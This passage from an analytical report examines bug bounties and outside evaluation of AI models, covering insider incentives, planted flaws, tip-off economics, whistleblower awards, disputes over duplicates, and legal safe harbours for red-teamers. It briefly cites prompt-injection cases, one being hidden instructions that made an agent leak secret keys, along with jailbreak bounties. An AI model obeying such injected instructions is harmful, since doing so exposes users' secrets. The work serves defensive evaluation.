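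Secrecy terms reduce the risk of leaks but make findings harder to check. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would tell the public that something is missing but not what it is.

METR's earlier reviews show how much can depend on private evidence. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It noted that the section relied heavily on private evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

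A clear statement about redactions helps readers judge a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions at the companies' request. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of relying on the four companies to describe their own models.

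That trust is harder to maintain when evaluators depend on the developer. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

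These ties can also influence advice about the field as a whole. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and could profit from the paper's recommendations. The disclosure lets readers take this conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. If the developer decides who gets access next time, even unpaid testers who value that advantage have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

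Shared knowledge can also lead outsiders to overlook the same flaws as staff. In the earlier example, staff had a 60% chance of finding a flaw and outsiders had an independent 30% chance, so together they had a 72% chance. Suppose the developer briefs the outsiders on what its staff consider most dangerous, and they then find 65% of the flaws that staff find but only 15% of those that staff miss. The outsiders' own success rate rises from 30% to 45%, but the two groups' combined rate falls from 72% to 66%.

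A developer can reduce this risk by letting outsiders search first and briefing them afterwards, although this takes longer. It can also tell them which areas staff haven't tested, or let them choose their own priorities. METR will have some of that freedom at OpenAI, where it can decide what to look for, but OpenAI has limited the first phase to an agreed training run.

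## Should developer staff be paid for the flaws they report?

A developer could pay its staff for the flaws they report, since they already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. Rewards make most sense for flaws that staff notice outside their normal duties, because many employees already look for flaws as part of their job. The payments would also need to be too small to make cheating worthwhile, because some employees could create flaws and then report them.

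### What a reward could add

Dynatrace, a software company that opened a bug bounty to its own employees, argues that outside testers must get to know a product well before they can test it, whereas its programmers work with the code every day and can start right away. In Gersbach and colleagues' crowd model, halving the lowest cost of searching attracts as many people as doubling the prize. If staff need less preparation, a developer could pay them less than outsiders and still make a search worth their time.

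A reward may also persuade staff to report flaws they would otherwise keep quiet about. Suppose an engineer notices that another team's safeguard fails on long documents. Writing a convincing report would take her a day and delay a colleague's launch, and her salary is the same either way. A payment of $1,000 might be enough to make her write it. Rethink Priorities warns that salaried testers have a conflict of interest when they assess their employer's system or their peers' work. A reward gives them a personal reason to find flaws, although they may still hold back because their managers decide who gets promoted.

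Whether paying staff is good value depends on how many flaws they would have reported anyway. If they report 80 a year without a reward and 90 with a reward of $1,000 per report, the developer pays $90,000 for ten extra reports, or $9,000 each. If the reward instead raises the number from 5 to 15, each extra report costs $1,500.

Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, claimed that outside researchers find only about 3% of bugs and that companies' own teams find the vast majority, according to Digital Trends' *Who's keeping your data safe?* Davidson was arguing against bug bounties, so the figure needs some caution. But if it is even roughly right, a company that paid staff at outsiders' rates would spend most of its bounty money on work that their salaries already cover. An economic model by Wagner (2018) follows the usual practice of paying outsiders for bugs that the company's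 own checks have missed.

### How paying for each flaw can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that staff create flaws to report. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) tells of a warehousing company that paid $10 to the tester who found a bug and $10 to the programmer who fixed it. By the fourth day, testers were running out of bugs, so programmers began leaving small mistakes for them to find. Average earnings rose from between $30 and $40 on the first day to $120, and the company ended the scheme after five days. The magazine offered readers money for stories of software disasters, so the details may not be reliable, but the incentive is clear enough, since each planted bug earned the pair $20.

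*Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (Raymond, 2009) describes a scheme without this problem. Raymond, a Microsoft developer, used his own money to pay testers for each bug in his code that he fixed. He and a tester could not have profited together by planting bugs, because the money would only have passed between them. He could have saved money by rejecting valid bugs, but the testers saw his decisions and could reopen a report. He paid a few dozen rewards on a small project, and the same rule would probably not work for an AI model built by hundreds of people.

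An employee who prepares training data for an AI developer could add examples that teach the model a bad habit, then report the habit for a reward. The developer could refuse to pay people for flaws in systems they have worked on, but that would exclude the employees who know best where to look.

Staff might also delay a report. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw two months before a contest with a $5,000 prize. Reporting it now earns her nothing. Even if there is a 50% chance that someone else will report it first, waiting earns her $2,500 on average, and the flaw goes unfixed in the meantime. A permanent reward of the same size removes her reason to wait, unless she expects the reward to rise.

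Rewards can also draw people away from more useful work, because a scheme that pays only for finding flaws does not reward preventing them. Shawn Davenport, GitHub's vice-president of security, told Digital Trends that his engineers' time was better spent on code quality and on helping developers think about security.

### When a tip-off is worthwhile

Barring staff from a bounty doesn't stop an employee from telling a friend about a flaw and sharing the money. Suppose the employee takes a share *s* of a bounty *B*. If the company catches her, she gets none of it and suffers a loss *L*, which could include her job, her shares and her reputation. If *p* is the chance that the company catches her, her expected gain is

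(1 − *p*)*sB* − *pL*.

A tip-off therefore isn't worthwhile when

*p* > *sB* / (*sB* + *L*).

With a bounty of $25,000, an equal split and a loss of $200,000, the threshold is 12,500 / 212,500, or about 5.9%, so the company needs to catch roughly one tip-off in 17. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. The table also includes an employee who has less to lose, perhaps because she is about to leave.

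| Bounty, split equally | Chance of detection needed if she would lose $200,000 | Chance needed if she would lose $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| $25,000 | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| $50,000 | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| $100,000 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| $1,000,000 | 71.4% | 90.9% |

The last two rows matter most. They show bounties of $50,000, OpenAI's top biology reward, and $1 million, the largest prize that Rethink Priorities proposed. When the bounty is $1 million, ordinary monitoring is unlikely to deter someone with little to lose. Staff with valuable shares are easier to deter. Even with a bounty that large, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter an employee who would lose $2 million.

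Paying staff for the flaws they report makes tip-offs less tempting. If the employee can earn a reward *R* by reporting the flaw herself, the threshold falls to (*sB* − *R*) / (*sB* + *L*). In the $25,000 example, a staff reward of $5,000 lowers it from 5.9% to 3.5%. A reward of $12,500 lowers it to zero, because she can earn as much by reporting the flaw as by tipping off her friend.

But a larger staff reward also makes it more tempting to plant a flaw. An employee who does this alone keeps the whole reward, so to deter her, the company's chance of catching her must exceed *R* / (*R* + *L*). For a reward of $12,500, this is again 5.9%. The choice depends partly on which kind of cheating is easier to detect. Far more employees can pass on a flaw than can create one unnoticed, which favours paying staff something.

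A staff reward doesn't help with flaws already in the company's records, because nobody can claim it for them. The company can check outside reports against its records and refuse to pay for duplicates, but that won't stop an employee from taking the information to another company whose system has the same weakness.

### The HackerOne employee

HackerOne discovered in 2022 that an employee had been reselling other people's reports of flaws. The employee had access to the company's report database from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven of its customers, according to The Stack. The Hacker News (2022) reports that the employee resubmitted the flaws from a fake account and received bounties for a handful of them.

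One customer became suspicious on 22 June after receiving a report in threatening language. It looked like a duplicate, which is common when several researchers find the same flaw, but the customer doubted it was a coincidence. HackerOne then traced the leak through its staff access records. Vice's *Bug Bounty Platform's Employee Abused Internal Access to Steal Bounties* reports that HackerOne dismissed the employee but did not disclose the person's name or earnings.

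We can't tell from this case how likely a company is to catch a cheating employee, because those who get away with it don't appear in the news. But the employee's risk grew with each tip-off. If each one had a 5% chance of exposing the employee, the chance of exposure over seven would be about 30%. Someone who approached one customer politely might have escaped notice.

HackerOne planned better access records, more staff to watch for insider threats, stricter screening of new employees and tighter separation of data, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. An AI developer could use the same measures, but if separating data keeps safety engineers from seeing reports of unfixed flaws, they can't look for related ones.

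### Internal bounties in practice

Dynatrace paid staff between $2.50 and $1,000 for a security bug, depending on its severity. Employees found nearly twice as many bugs as the company had expected and used up the budget, so the company doubled it. By the tip-off reasoning, a maximum of $1,000 is also fairly safe, because someone who would lose $200,000 if caught won't plant a flaw to earn $1,000 when the chance of detection is above 0.5%.

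Checking the programme's reports took time that the security team could have spent on testing, and employees with a security background were better at arguing that a bug was severe. Dynatrace still planned a second season with a larger budget and more participants.

Pluralsight, an online training company, gave employees collectable coins instead of cash. The coins cost about $5 each and carried puzzles that led to secret web pages. The company accepted any security problem, including a door that didn't close properly, and received its first report within three days. It has awarded more than 100 coins. The security team checked every finding and limited each person to one coin a quarter to discourage people from writing bad code just to report it. Employees who found another problem in the same quarter could report it at once and receive the coin later.

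Both companies considered their programmes successful, but neither reports how many of the problems staff would have mentioned without a reward. A first season may also produce more reports than later ones because it clears a backlog of known problems. Shutterstock, the stock photography company, once rewarded its staff for finding bugs. Digital Trends reports that it later moved on to paying outside researchers, but gives no evidence that the internal programme had failed.

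### Paying for what managers ignore

An internal bounty is little use to an employee whose managers already know about a flaw and have decided not to fix it. For that employee, a whistleblower award is in effect a bounty, paid by an outside authority that can act on the information.

The best-known example is the programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It pays people who volunteer original information if that information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties and repayments. Whistleblowers in a case share between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If the SEC orders a company to pay $10 million but collects only $4 million, they share between $400,000 and $1.2 million.

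According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency can pay a higher percentage for important information, for help with the investigation and for using the company's own reporting system first, which is optional. When the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

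The rules also address two of the main objections to paying insiders. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because people had waited too long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A developer could write similar reductions into an internal bounty.

Few people can count on being paid. In the same year, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. In the 2026 fiscal year, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency less generous than it used to be. Awards had reached about $600 million in 2023 (National Law Review, *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*).

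Future awards also depend on how many cases the SEC brings and how much money it recovers. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 fiscal year (SEC, 2026), down from $17.9 billion the year before, or about $2.7 billion after adjustments, according to the National Law Review. Whistleblowers can share only what the SEC collects, so this drop will probably leave less for them.

### Does money make people report?

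*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that access to information and the prospect of a reward significantly affected whether someone became a whistleblower. Reputation seemed to be a weak incentive, except for journalists covering large cases.

In a 2007 version of the study, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, more than auditors (14%) or the SEC (6%). In a later version with 216 cases, employees were still the largest group, at 17%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

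The evidence on monetary rewards comes from frauds against the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced fraud detection without increasing the number of frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to other corporate fraud.

This is better evidence than the number of tips the SEC receives, because an award can come long after the tip that earned it, and two people sent more than 14,000 of the 24,000 tips in 2024. So the rise in tips from 18,000 in 2023 to 27,000 in 2025, while awards fell by about 90%, isn't good evidence that money doesn't matter.

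The fraud study covers only frauds that came to light, and frauds against the government may differ from others in ways unrelated to rewards. The payments can also be far larger than a typical bug bounty. The study supports paying people to take a serious personal risk, but it offers little evidence on whether an extra $500 would make an engineer report a flaw to her own manager.

An employee of an AI company can already apply for an SEC whistleblower award, but only for information about a breach of securities law. Misleading investors about safety tests might be such a breach, but releasing a model with a dangerous flaw might not be if the company misled no one. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage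 serious safety incidents, and it offers them no award.

Awards for AI safety would probably need a different basis from the SEC's. Many dangerous flaws break no law, so there would be no penalty money to share. A regulator could instead pay a fixed amount after confirming that a company had known about a serious flaw and left it in place.

### Other ways to reward staff

A salary is the simplest way to pay people whose job is to look for flaws. On a salary, they have no reason to plant flaws or save them for a contest, and the developer can assign them to areas where they are likely to find nothing. But with only a salary, an employee on another team gains little by reporting a problem she notices.

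A team bonus can encourage people to help one another, but it weakens each person's incentive. If ten people split $10,000 equally, the person who finds the flaw gets only $1,000. A bonus for each flaw also gives the team a reason to tolerate a member planting one. The developer could instead reduce the team's bonus for every serious flaw that outsiders find after release. The team would then want to find flaws early, but it would also want to dismiss outsiders' reports, so someone else would have to judge those reports.

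Recognition, like Pluralsight's coins, costs little and gives people little reason to cheat. It suits small problems that staff are willing to mention when asked, but it is unlikely to persuade an employee to challenge a manager or delay an important release.

An engineer could also resign and then claim an outsider's bounty for a flaw she already knew about. Making former staff wait before they can claim bounties makes this less attractive. If the wait is six months and there is a 5% chance each week that someone else will report the flaw, the chance that it is still unreported at the end is about 26%, so a $50,000 bounty is worth only about $13,200 to her on average. But if she waits anyway, the flaw stays open for months, and she could still have a friend claim the money at once. A developer could reduce both risks by asking departing employees to report every flaw they know of and paying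 them the normal staff reward before they leave.

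## Can outsiders trust a developer that knows more than they do to judge and pay?

An outsider who reports a flaw, unlike an employee, usually has to take the developer's word on whether the flaw is new and how serious it is. Only the developer can see its list of known flaws, its internal severity grades and any unannounced fixes. It could therefore reject a valid report by calling it a duplicate, out of scope or minor, and the outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. The outsider also has to describe the flaw before the developer decides whether to pay, and can no longer withhold that information if the developer refuses.

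Suppose a bounty offers $20,000, but honest finders expect to receive it only 40% of the time. Finding a flaw is worth $8,000 to them before costs. In Gersbach and colleagues' large-crowd model, with a lowest search cost of $2,500 and a 50% chance that each searcher finds the flaw, this doubt cuts the expected number of searchers from about eight to two and the chance that anyone finds the flaw from 98% to 64%.

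These figures are the same whether the developer cheats or people only think it does. An honest developer with a reputation for cheating would have to offer $50,000 to attract as many people as a trusted one offering $20,000, and it would pay the full amount.

Outsiders' distrust also favours insiders. Suppose an employee knows what the company accepts and expects payment 90% of the time, so the same prize is worth $18,000 to her. In a lottery contest against the outsider, she would spend about $3,800 on effort and the outsider about $1,700. If both expected payment 90% of the time, each would spend $4,500.

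### Duplicates and severity grades

Duplicates make up 30% to 40% of the reports that bug bounties receive, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Many refusals of reports as duplicates must be honest, since hunters tend to look for the same easy flaws, but a hunter can't tell whether a particular refusal is. Google's definition of a duplicate, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, covers issues that an outside researcher has already reported. It doesn't mention flaws that only staff have found, which are the hardest for an outsider to check.

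*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 bug hunters and a separate survey of 159. Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment, usually over whether the bug counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Five thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying. Two said they might keep quiet about a possible bug to avoid an argument over scope, and one said that frustration made exploiting a bug more attractive. The interviewees didn't all discuss the same topics, so these numbers don't show how common each complaint is. In the survey, slow or missing replies ranked as the worst problem and disappointing decisions came second.

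Reviewers have complaints too. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), one maintainer described people who chose the maximum for every severity rating to see if they could get away with it. A reviewer who expects exaggeration may mark down every report, including those rated honestly.

Reputation may also affect a report's outcome. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, analysed 9,942 published HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs with nearly identical content but different outcomes. The person with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations.

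Some of these differences may be justified. In one pair of reports, a software company fixed a weakness reported by a hunter with a reputation score of 8,342. A different organisation took no action on the same kind of weakness, reported by a hunter with a score of 44, because an attacker could not have used it to change anything sensitive. Accepted reports also raise a hunter's score, which may explain part of the correlation.

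A high severity rating doesn't guarantee a high payment either. In 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed Anthropic that hidden instructions could make one of its AI agents leak secret keys. Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet about the flaws*. GitHub dismissed a similar report from Guan as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but later paid $500.

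### Flaws that appear only some of the time

An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt, a difficulty that is less common in ordinary software. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI considers rewards for flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if there is a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI decides the amount and pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear recommendations for fixing them. Someone who knows how OpenAI trained the model could suggest a fix far more easily than someone who has only used it.

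*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the Effective Altruism Forum post, calls the 50% requirement far too strict. It also quotes a more flexible version, under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks with a serious effect if the researcher can show the result wasn't a "one-off fluke". OpenAI doesn't publish which submissions it has accepted and refused, so outsiders can't tell which standard it applies in practice.

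The 50% rule doesn't apply to jailbreaks, so the post's example of a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak is a better argument against excluding jailbreaks than against the rule. But unreliable hijacking attacks can be dangerous too. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it in an email to 1,000 people's agents will hijack about ten of them.

Checking a report of a rare flaw can take a lot of staff time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears 1% of the time, staff would have to try about 300 times, compared with five times for a flaw that appears half the time. At two minutes per attempt, that would take ten hours instead of ten minutes. Google describes the same problem in its review of the first year of its AI bounty. When staff can't reproduce a flaw, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong or the flaw appears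 only once in a hundred attempts. Further training can also make a flaw disappear and come back.

Google had received more than 140 reports by then. Even without the recent flood of AI-written reports, staff were checking about six for each one that led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that in its other bounties.

A strict threshold also creates disputes. If an attack works 60% of the time and staff try it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that they will see fewer than five successes and reject a valid report. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many attempts it makes.

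A developer could accept less reliable attacks without doing all the checking itself by asking the reporter for a record of every attempt, including failures, and comparing it with its own server logs. It could then base the reward on how often the attack works and how much harm each success would cause.

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the session of the person who uses them, which makes the harm hard to assess. It is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. And there may be no limit to their number. These are good reasons not to promise a reward for every jailbreak, but a developer can still pay for passing a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team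 to do it with several prompts. The rules promised nothing for partial success, so anyone who fell short depended on OpenAI's discretion.

### Proving that a flaw was already known

A developer can prove that it knew about a flaw by making a sealed list before the bounty opens, much as a sponsor can commit to a planted flaw. It writes an entry for each known flaw, adds a long random code and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprints with a date. Nobody can work out an entry from its fingerprint, but changing a single word would change the fingerprint. If the developer later refuses a report as already known, it shows the reporter the entry and code, and the reporter checks that the fingerprint matches.

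Staff will keep finding flaws, so the developer would have to add new fingerprints regularly, perhaps every week. It could include blank entries to hide how many flaws it knows about.

Vague entries are a more serious problem. A developer whose sealed list included "the model sometimes gives dangerous advice in long conversations" could use that entry to refuse hundreds of different reports. Each entry should therefore contain a working example and the steps to reproduce it. Even then, someone has to decide whether a reported flaw is the same as the one on the list, and the list can't be used to resolve disputes about severity.

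Some bounty programmes for blockchain software already have similar rules. Immunefi, which runs such programmes, promises in the rules of its own programme that if it rejects a report because the issue was already known, it will prove that it was. Another Immunefi programme, *Audit Comp*, pays 25% of the normal reward for a flaw that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

Paying part of the prize for flaws that staff already knew about reduces both the outsider's risk and the developer's temptation to lie. If the full prize is $20,000 and a known flaw earns $5,000, falsely claiming that a flaw was already known would save the developer $15,000 instead of $20,000. The developer also learns that outsiders can find the flaw without help, which makes fixing it more urgent. But partial payment would give employees a reason to tip off friends about flaws already in the company's records.

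Paying for copies of another outsider's report is riskier. If every copy earned 25%, a finder could ask ten friends to submit the same flaw, and together they could collect another $50,000. In Bavly and colleagues' search game, generous pay for duplicates can also lead people to search the same area and leave other areas untested. Splitting a small fixed sum among everyone who reports the same flaw would limit both problems.

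Recognition may be enough for some people. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that being added to the original report, even without payment, reassured them that the company wasn't lying when it called their report a duplicate.

### Outside judges and published decisions

Bounty platforms offer to mediate disputes, but they generally can't overrule the company. Eight of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Four thought that platforms favoured the companies that pay them. Those who liked mediation said it helped to explain technical points to a company's staff.

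Immunefi has designed a stronger system for handling disputes over validity and payment. It is meant to produce a final, binding decision and then enforce payment if necessary. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2024) offered $30,000 in rewards for finding flaws in the system's software. A judge in an AI programme would also need access to the version of the model that the outsider tested, because the developer might have changed it since.

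Appeals work better for large rewards than for small ones. Suppose an appeal takes five hours of a hunter's time, worth $50 an hour, and succeeds half the time. It is worthwhile only if the disputed amount is more than $500. That is twice the average recent payment from OpenAI's safety bounty, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. For smaller rewards, an outside reviewer could check a random sample of refused reports and publish the error rate. If 10% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

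The choice of judges can also affect who enters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests* describes research in which people submitted more ideas for making surveys engaging when the judges were their peers rather than managers, because they could more easily guess what their peers would like. Peer judges also received more novel ideas, while managers received more useful ones. Judging a flaw report depends less on taste than judging a survey idea, but someone still has to decide how harmful the flaw is. Putting some outside researchers on the panel might make its decisions easier for entrants to predict.

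It would also help if companies published examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid and the reasons, leaving out dangerous details, as the Effective Altruism Forum post recommends. Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked GPT-5 to judge reports about leaked information, and it recognised only 29% of those that reviewers had rejected. This rose to 33% when it was given a list of the systems covered by each programme, and to 86% when it was given similar past reports with reasons for any rejections. Human hunters may learn differently from an AI model, but the result suggests that they would learn much more from past decisions than from a list of what is in scope.

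### Legal protection for testers

Testers also risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work that safety testers do. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and replacing the accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars.

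They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also tries not to suspend their accounts, and offers an appeal if it does. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve testers in advance, so that the company wouldn't choose its own testers.

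A safe harbour gives testers little protection if the company alone decides who qualifies. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues argued that the company should not make this decision. Their proposal would protect only people who could later show they had followed the rules, so a criminal could not escape responsibility just by claiming to be a researcher. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

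Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In a 2024 copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promises legal protection for research on model behaviour but generally offers no reward for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

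HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company could keep both promises and still suspend a researcher's account. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

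Legal protection affects who takes part. Of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 considered bounties without a safe harbour risky, and 6 said they wouldn't take part in one. An employee testing the same system at work already has the company's permission.

### The right to publish

A developer has a reason to judge reports fairly if outsiders can publish the ones it refuses. It can avoid paying a reward by calling a serious flaw minor, but it risks embarrassment when other people see the evidence. If the flaw really is minor, publication does little harm. The rules could therefore let people publish any refused report after a fixed period. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period for keeping a reported vulnerability confidential.

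According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's general disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure but only three allowed anonymous reports. It found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The paper's own tool lets a person send one form to several developers and independent organisations, so a developer that refuses a report would know that others had a copy.

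Users also need to know about flaws that a developer has accepted as real. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan, but The Next Web reports that none of them published a security advisory, so people using older versions may not know they are at risk. In its policy on security vulnerabilities, OpenAI promises a public page of confirmed cases, with credit for the people who reported them if they want it.

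Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes sign non-disclosure agreements, so they cannot show the public a jailbreak that the company wrongly rejected. These programmes have the strongest need for an outside judge who can see both the jailbreak and the company's record of known flaws.
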